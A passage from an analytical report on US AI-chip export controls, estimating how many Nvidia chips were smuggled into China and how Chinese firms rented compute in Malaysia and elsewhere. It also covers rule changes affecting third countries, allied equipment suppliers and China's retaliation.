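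The controls may have helped Huawei most with software. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Huawei's CANN platform therefore had few demanding users to expose its faults, but it now has more. Huawei has opened much of CANN's code to outside programmers, and its 950 chip can run programs structured like those written for Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei counts 5,200 active developers a month and more than 40 models trained on Ascend from the start, according to Clubic.

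Epoch AI judges that CANN is still years behind CUDA, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. But software improves with use, and developing it doesn't require EUV machines or HBM. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek updated its own computing software in late November 2026 to run better on the 950DT. Such work lets developers get more from each Ascend chip and makes them less likely to return to Nvidia if the restrictions end.

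## Trade data, court cases and audits: how many chips were smuggled

Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so buyers in China have a strong reason to get Nvidia chips in breach of US rules. Nobody records how many they obtain this way. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. The true number of H100-equivalents could be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

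### Estimating a hidden flow

A smuggled chip can leave traces when someone buys it for a customer outside China, when it crosses a border, where customs officers may record it, and when someone sells it to a Chinese user. Analysts can count the traces at any of these points, but they then have to guess how many chips left none. For example, 100,000 known smuggled chips would imply a total of 400,000 if investigators usually find a quarter of what is smuggled, or a million if they find only a tenth.

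Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts from court cases and news investigations about chips that left the legitimate supply chain in 2024 and 2025. Its resale estimate starts from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. Nearly every smuggled chip should be both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

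The diversion estimate draws on 12 alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves six chips that a student carried. The two largest involve Super Micro's servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Together they make up nearly 90% of the total, so its accuracy depends mainly on the evidence in those two cases.

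Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers in question got there, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It then lowers its estimate by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. Nobody has measured this share for chips, but the study estimates it at about 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80% (a note in the same study gives 10–60%). The estimate is based partly on research showing that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

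A simplified version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each assumption. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20% leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing different values from each range, and gets a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

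### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate depends on reporting by journalists who looked for sellers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order for 2,000.

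Based on such reports, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips. But a few very large sellers, whom journalists may not have met, can raise the total a lot. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers because the user arranges the import. Its resale estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

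The market for smuggled chips seems to have grown in 2025. The Financial Times found that Chinese distributors sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. They charged about $489,000 for a server, roughly 50% above the American price, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. Nvidia said there was no evidence of any diversion, and the newspaper found no sign that Nvidia knew of the sales. The 50% premium raises costs for Chinese developers, but it also suggests that a buyer with enough money could find chips without much trouble.

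Epoch AI's final figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either range. Averaging narrows the range because a low error in one estimate often offsets a high error in the other. Errors offset less if both estimates are wrong for the same reason, and both use some of the same news reports and cases.

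Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. About half of the difference between this total and Epoch AI's comes from Epoch AI's higher count of chips, and the rest from its assumption that more of them were powerful recent models. Epoch AI also took its assumptions about sellers from Grunewald and Fist, so all three estimates share some guesses, and their overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

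### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

Customs records offer a way to look for smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Two countries should record each shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. A smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from the exporting country but much less reason to hide it from China, where buying restricted Nvidia chips is legal. Smuggling could therefore show up as Chinese imports with no matching exports.

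In September 2026 Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimated that the $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times involved 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. At the same prices, $3.2 billion would buy the equivalent of about 140,000 H100s, a fifth of Epoch AI's total for smuggling by all routes.

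Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, and it has other possible explanations. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where it is going next. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to China through Hong Kong, China may record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia records them as exports to Hong Kong. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that United Nations trade data list Hong Kong and China separately. Malaysia also has large server factories. TrendForce reports that Super Micro's plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also has a plant there.

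This difference in recording could also hide smuggling. A Taiwanese-made server that passes through Malaysia should appear in Chinese records as an import from Taiwan, so it would not add to the Malaysian gap.

Other explanations either account for too little of the gap or are uncertain. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but these add only a few per cent, while the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports. The customs category for servers also includes ordinary machines without AI chips, so some of the missing exports may have been legal to sell.

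Large imports into Malaysia don't prove diversion either. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and they needed servers. But that month's shipments alone were worth more than half of the two-year gap of $3.2 billion, so smugglers could have taken $3.2 billion of servers without taking most of what Malaysia imported.

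Seizures show that at least some smuggling takes place. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips in June 2026 and another 30, worth about $12.2 million, in October. Officials linked both shipments to a syndicate that they suspected of five smuggling attempts. They said the October shipment was going to another Asian country but would not name it (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026).

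### Procurement records and military buyers

Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders and contracts, which sometimes name the chips and the buyer. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searches these records. The US government provides most of C4ADS's funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

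For a 2024 New York Times investigation, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. Since then, Beihang University has bought a workstation with four A100s and the Harbin Institute of Technology has bought a system with eight, according to Techzine's *Supermicro servers in the hands of Chinese universities*. Both universities have close military ties.

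These orders are tiny. At 30% of full speed, eight A100s would take about 13 years to do the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. But a military laboratory can also benefit from running existing models, and eight A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could run the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which anyone can download.

The newer records are also mostly for small orders. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, but C4ADS uses "ties" broadly. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) includes Shanghai Maritime University because the university has supplied a research institute that belongs to a state shipbuilder. The university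 wanted the chips to control a container terminal remotely and had not yet awarded the contract.

Kondi also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. She concludes that her findings almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named in the documents. Private companies, which buy most of China's AI chips, don't have to publish tenders. Procurement records are therefore good evidence that particular bodies wanted or bought restricted chips, but poor evidence of how many chips were smuggled. They don't always show a recent breach, since a supplier could have imported an A100 legally before October 2022.

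The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List for military ties. The customers included a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Some customers asked for Nvidia chips in their tenders, but the records did not show that every deal included them.

### What court files establish

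Court cases give dates, models and quantities that other sources rarely have. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted chips to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw co-founded the American server maker Super Micro, Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor.

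Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent most of them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the only amount they specifically say reached China is $510 million, in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's count, that is about 16,000 of the 80,000 chips. For the rest, Epoch AI relies on the prosecutors' statement that the buyer had nowhere to put so many servers and that "most" went to China.

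The servers' power needs give some support to that argument. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. News reports identify the buyer as a Bangkok company, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Sun pleaded guilty to four charges in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November, while Chang remains a fugitive, according to *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware). The same article reports that investigators traced the servers to Alibaba, which denies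 receiving them.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company said in August that an independent investigation found that its current senior management did not know of the alleged scheme, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but no trial has yet tested the $2.5 billion figure or how much of it reached China.

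A smaller case shows that a scheme's total value can far exceed the value of the chips that get through. Alan Hao Hsu, from the Houston area, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said the authorities had stopped about $100 million of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that appear to have reached China. The US attorney said such chips could help design weapons and operate drones, but prosecutors did not say what these ones were used for.

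### The Megaspeed audit

An audit compares the chips a company bought with the chips an inspector can find. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000.

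Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Governments have not settled the question either. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, though a Malaysian ministry was still investigating. Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to take a full inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Later that month the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, which blocks almost all shipments to it. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June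 2025, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

The outcome matters for the national estimate as well as for Megaspeed. The simplified calculation above gives these totals, in H100-equivalents, for different assumptions about the missing chips and the detection rate:

| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | 80% of smuggling detected | 25% detected | 10% detected |
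|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140,000 | 430,000 | 1.1 million |
| Half | 190,000 | 610,000 | 1.5 million |
| All | 250,000 | 790,000 | 2.0 million |

If Nvidia did find every chip, the middle estimate falls by almost a third. The detection rate affects the estimate far more, and no one can determine it by auditing a single company.

Other evidence could raise the total. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips to China. That would be about half of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled there by all routes. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 Megaspeed had bought.

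### Where the chips are now

All these methods show that chips left the legal supply chain better than they show where the chips ended up. In November 2026, for instance, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte said that it had delivered the rack legally and that the contract barred resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The serial numbers do not show who moved the rack to Shanghai.

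Evidence about who uses smuggled chips is also thin. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, an obscure company may buy smuggled chips that a leading AI developer then uses, so sales records alone can't show which models benefited.

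It is also unclear how many smuggled chips are in the same cluster. Smugglers may have brought in many times the roughly 40,000 H100s that a large training run needs, but chips scattered among hundreds of buyers can't support such a run. A company with 300 chips can run models for customers or do small experiments. A buyer who received most of the Super Micro servers could build a large cluster, given enough power and networking equipment, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

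Epoch AI's total includes chips that entered China by the end of 2025, including any that no longer work or have not been installed. Nvidia's location-reporting software is unlikely to find them, because owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to use it.

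## How the restrictions reach third countries

A Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip without smuggling it by renting it from a data centre in another country, which was generally legal until November 2026. Renting became a large business, mostly in Malaysia, and the US government eventually responded by regulating the data centres. The chip rules now affect many countries they were not aimed at. Some have lost customers, and others have negotiated better access.

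The oldest of the rules that bind third countries is the re-export licence, which a company needs to move a controlled product from one foreign country to another. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software without licences, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Foreign data centres must now limit how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The US government also presses allied governments to restrict their companies' sales of chipmaking machines. China can retaliate by withholding materials, which hurts any country that buys them.

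### Renting chips in Johor

Building a data centre costs much less in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, than in Singapore itself. Malaysia had roughly two dozen data-centre sites in 2020 and 46 working data centres in 2025, according to CNA's *Malaysia's curb on non-AI data centres seen as 'strategic throttle'*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that it had 55 by November 2026, out of 117 approved projects. About 60% are in Johor. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* puts data centres and cloud computing at 35.2% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion.

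In 2021 Beijing published a three-year plan that called on Chinese data-centre operators to expand abroad, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. Malaysia suited them because it is friendly with Beijing, has many Chinese speakers and welcomes data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

Often one company owns the building, another buys the servers and installs them there, and a third rents the computing power. According to ChinaTalk, for instance, Megaspeed at one point planned to take 68 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba. Nvidia sells to the second company, so it may never deal with the final user.

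Moving the data can be harder than renting the chips. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model. At the usual eight chips per server, they had rented about 2,400 chips. If those were H100s, that is about three times as many as a data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

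By late 2026 renting had grown far larger in scale. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The Singapore-based operator DayOne runs two of them and Bridge runs the third. Smaller sites that Epoch AI doesn't track could make the business less concentrated than this suggests. ByteDance, for example, also runs a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours.

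Sources disagree about how much computing capacity ByteDance uses in Johor. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that it leases about 90% of the state's capacity. But a source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok, which ByteDance owns, accounts for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and uses the space for ordinary processors instead of GPUs. ChinaTalk notes that 69% of DayOne's revenue comes from a single technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Bookings can include space that DayOne has not built yet, so the 40% and 69% figures could both be right. ByteDance's use of the space matters because the November rule doesn't restrict ordinary processors and exempts GPUs used only for recommender systems.

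### The permit rule and the 80% figure

Malaysia reportedly began tracking Nvidia chips in early 2025 after pressure from Washington (Lim, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*, 2025). By the summer, US officials were drafting limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, according to the law firm Baker Botts. On 14 July, Malaysia announced that exporters of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit and would have to notify the government at least 30 days ahead (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). The Commerce Department later shelved the draft limits. If the permit rule contributed to that decision, it helped give Malaysia 16 months without a new American licence requirement.

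The procedure is less strict than the announcement suggests. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, exporters must submit an assessment form if their chips meet the technical specifications and the shipment may involve a "restricted activity". Officials then decide whether the exporter needs a permit. The procedure covers chips from any country, including China, but relies on exporters to report their own suspicious shipments. It also left Chinese companies free to use American chips inside Malaysia.

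According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. It doesn't give the source of this figure or the months compared, so readers can't check it. The most likely source is Chinese customs records, because the figure is for Chinese imports. The figure is worth investigating, but it won't be established until someone publishes the monthly numbers.

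Even if the figure is accurate, the permit rule may not have caused the whole fall. Buyers may have rushed servers out of Malaysia before the rule, which would make the later drop look larger. Smugglers may also have changed routes, and C4ADS (2026) traced diverted shipments through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia. Others may have declared their servers as other goods. Associated Press reports that the 30 servers Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were falsely declared as electric components. If importers gave the same description in China, the server statistics would miss servers that still arrived there.

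Server shipments from Malaysia to China were also small compared with the rental business. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of them in 2024 and 2025, or about $160 million a month. At the black-market prices Epoch AI used, 80% of that monthly amount would buy roughly 5,600 H100-equivalents, while the sites in Johor and Batam added about 70,000 a month in 2026. Chinese companies therefore gained far more computing power by renting in the region than they lost in shipments from Malaysia, even if all of those shipments were AI servers and the permit rule stopped them all.

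### Malaysia after the November 2026 rule

The limit on renting affected Malaysian projects within days. Damac, a Dubai-based operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase and gave up its deposit the day after the rule took effect. It had announced the deal four days earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal article. Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. It is unclear how long the halt will last. One cloud executive said nobody knew how to apply for the licences, although the 90-day deadline was already running.

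Lenders have become cautious too. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that the bank had paused new deals with data centres and GPU operators and expected to wait three to six months for clarity. DayOne has put off its stock market listing, and AirTrunk, another operator with large sites in Malaysia, has postponed raising $1.5 billion.

A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built. Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in its price, half of it for Chinese clients. Keeping such reservations will now cost more, because Malaysia plans to make data centres pay for contracted electricity even if they don't use it. Lee Ting Han, the Johor official responsible for investment, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations.

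Local opposition and limits on water use, as well as American rules, are slowing data-centre construction in Malaysia. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes protests against a data-centre complex in Johor and a state ban on the most water-intensive designs, which can use 50 million litres a day. An official in Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, said data centres had brought little benefit to the wider local economy. A fall in construction in 2027 could therefore not be attributed to the chip rule alone.

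Malaysia has responded by helping to enforce the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said operators unwilling to comply with US rules should not operate in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post reports that the government has told data centres with chips made on 5-nanometre or newer processes to follow the BIS rule. The government has also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. It admits that Malaysia has no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips.

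Data centres will also have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Comparing the two could help inspectors find missing chips, because AI servers use a lot of power and a data centre would use less than expected if some of its servers had left the country. Malaysia has good reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting.

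Until recently the United States had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, based in Singapore. It is now adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand. But inspections have limits. According to an indictment cited by the Wall Street Journal, an officer went to a warehouse in the region in December 2025 to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones.

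### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Malaysia's neighbours face the same licence requirement but have different things to lose. Singapore matters mainly as a place to do business. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but this includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease advanced chips to ByteDance, has lost access to about $500 million of credit since the rule appeared. Singapore had tried to show that it polices the trade itself. In March 2025 it charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China (Fortune, 2025).

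US officials feared in 2025 that chips were reaching China through Thailand. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the best American systems. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, although renting was still legal.

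In Indonesia, the American company Oracle gave up a Chinese customer before the rule existed. It had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years but cancelled the lease in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. Outside Johor, most of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at Oracle's site on Batam.

Brazil is the only country outside Southeast Asia among the five that BIS singled out for diversion risk, and Nvidia's reported halt to shipments does not include it. The main effect on Brazil so far has been a licence requirement.

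The treatment of these countries has changed a great deal since the AI Diffusion Rule:

| Country | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Terms for buying advanced chips, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | National cap | Licence, except for American companies whose suppliers report shipments |
| United Arab Emirates | National cap | Licence, except for approved buyers |
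| Saudi Arabia | National cap | Licence, as since 2023 |
| India, Poland, Switzerland | National cap | No general licence requirement |
| Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | No cap | No general licence requirement |

The limit on renting to Chinese customers applies in all of them.

### Negotiated access in the Gulf

The Gulf states got chips by bargaining directly with Washington. The United Arab Emirates signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States in May 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

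The UAE then got much better terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a country group made up mostly of close allies. UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive AI chips without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its cloud company Core42 have the same right for 270 days, until 6 April 2027 according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval.

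In return, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States, and committed to preventing diversion. BIS also mentioned the UAE's military partnership with the United States. A country without oil money or American bases might therefore struggle to get the same terms. Private UAE companies outside the approved list benefit less because they have to ask BIS for approval through a process that The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls undefined.

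American companies can therefore build large data centres in the UAE, which gains investment and local computing power. But the United States can still influence which local companies grow, and the temporary approval gives G42 a strong reason to keep the US government satisfied.

### The middle tier of the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule's cap gave India and most other countries a basic allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Johor and Batam sites added around 14 times that amount in ten months of 2026. Exceptions for approved cloud companies would have allowed more, but the Chinese rental business probably could not have grown so large under the cap.

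CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in this tier, such as India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, would turn to open-source AI and that China would become the leader in it. It considered the harm to Malaysia especially great because Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

India got what it wanted without making a deal like the UAE's, because the administration dropped the rule. It can buy chips for its own use, but Indian data centres face the same limit on Chinese customers as Malaysian ones. Poland and Switzerland are in a similar position. Israel, also in the middle tier, no longer faces a cap, but its chip designers now have more trouble getting advanced chips made. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers that BIS has not already approved.

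### Allied suppliers

The October 2022 controls began without the allies whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Mondaq noted at the time that the controls' long-term effect would depend greatly on those allies joining. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's EUV machines from China since 2019 under American pressure. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for some of the more advanced of ASML's older machines. BIS extended its own equipment controls that October, apparently to match them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

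The Dutch and Japanese governments kept some authority over their companies' exports by adopting their own controls. The American rules of December 2024 covered certain foreign machines that contain even one US-made chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every chipmaking machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules affect virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. BIS exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands but not from South Korea.

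The allies also kept up a large trade with China in less advanced machines. The Netherlands and Japan were still China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA. China's direct imports from the United States fell 34% to about $2 billion, while those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion and those from Singapore rose 17% to $5.7 billion. American toolmakers have factories in Southeast Asia, so the fall in direct imports does not mean that China has stopped buying American technology.

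South Korea has more to lose because its memory companies have factories in China as well as customers there. Samsung makes about 30% of its NAND, the memory that stores data when the power is off, in China. SK Hynix makes about 37% of its NAND and 35% of its DRAM there (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). Both companies had American waivers to send equipment to these plants. BIS withdrew the waivers in August 2025 and said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. It later gave the companies annual licences for 2026. The plants can stay open, but without better technology they will fall further behind each year.

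Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, warned in Asia Financial's *US Ends Chip Waiver For TSMC To Supply Its Chinese Fabs* that Chinese memory companies could take the Korean firms' market unless Washington restricted the Chinese companies too. Losing Chinese sales of high-bandwidth memory has probably cost Korea much less, because other customers will buy all it can make during the worldwide shortage.

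The November 2026 rule affected the foundries next. TSMC told Chinese designers that it would halt affected orders on 16-nanometre and newer processes unless they obtained US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. It will generally still make their chips on 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. They must now get a licence or compete for SMIC's limited capacity.

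Samsung also suspended some shipments. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, but it is not clear whether their orders were among those suspended. The pause also affects smartphone chips, which TSMC makes for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider expects US officials to license those chips but thinks the process could delay production significantly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that TSMC has also put some orders from non-Chinese designers on hold while it checks them. A rule about Chinese AI could therefore delay a small Asian company's car chips by months.

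### How China has retaliated

China has few ways to restrict advanced chips, but it dominates the supply of several materials. In December 2024, a day after the American rules on memory and equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some specialised chips and optical parts. China also claimed authority over re-exports, as the United States does, warning that companies in other countries would break Chinese law if they passed the materials on to American buyers.

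Rare earths gave China more leverage. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets in cars, weapons and precision machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Factories in Europe, Japan and India ran short even though their governments had not imposed the tariffs.

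On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced a much broader rule. It would have required a Chinese licence for many goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Read strictly, the rule could have covered ASML's machines and the factories that use them.

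The two governments reached a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October rule for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries in response to the trade negotiations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rare-earth threat helped delay an American export control, which years of diplomatic protests had not done. It was not the only reason for the delay, since the talks also covered tariffs.

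On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The new American rule on subsidiaries would have covered the company. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November after talks with China.

Beijing has been less harsh towards Southeast Asia. When Malaysia investigated Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in 2025, China's foreign ministry said it opposed coercing other countries to restrict cooperation with China, according to Fortune. The ministry directed the complaint at Washington. Malaysia is a large trading partner and hosts Chinese data centres, so punishing it would also hurt Chinese companies.

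### Do the restrictions push countries towards Chinese chips?

The cases so far give little support to the common argument that countries which can't rely on American chips will buy Chinese ones. CSIS's warning about the Diffusion Rule is one version of this argument. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement within about a day. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US law. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

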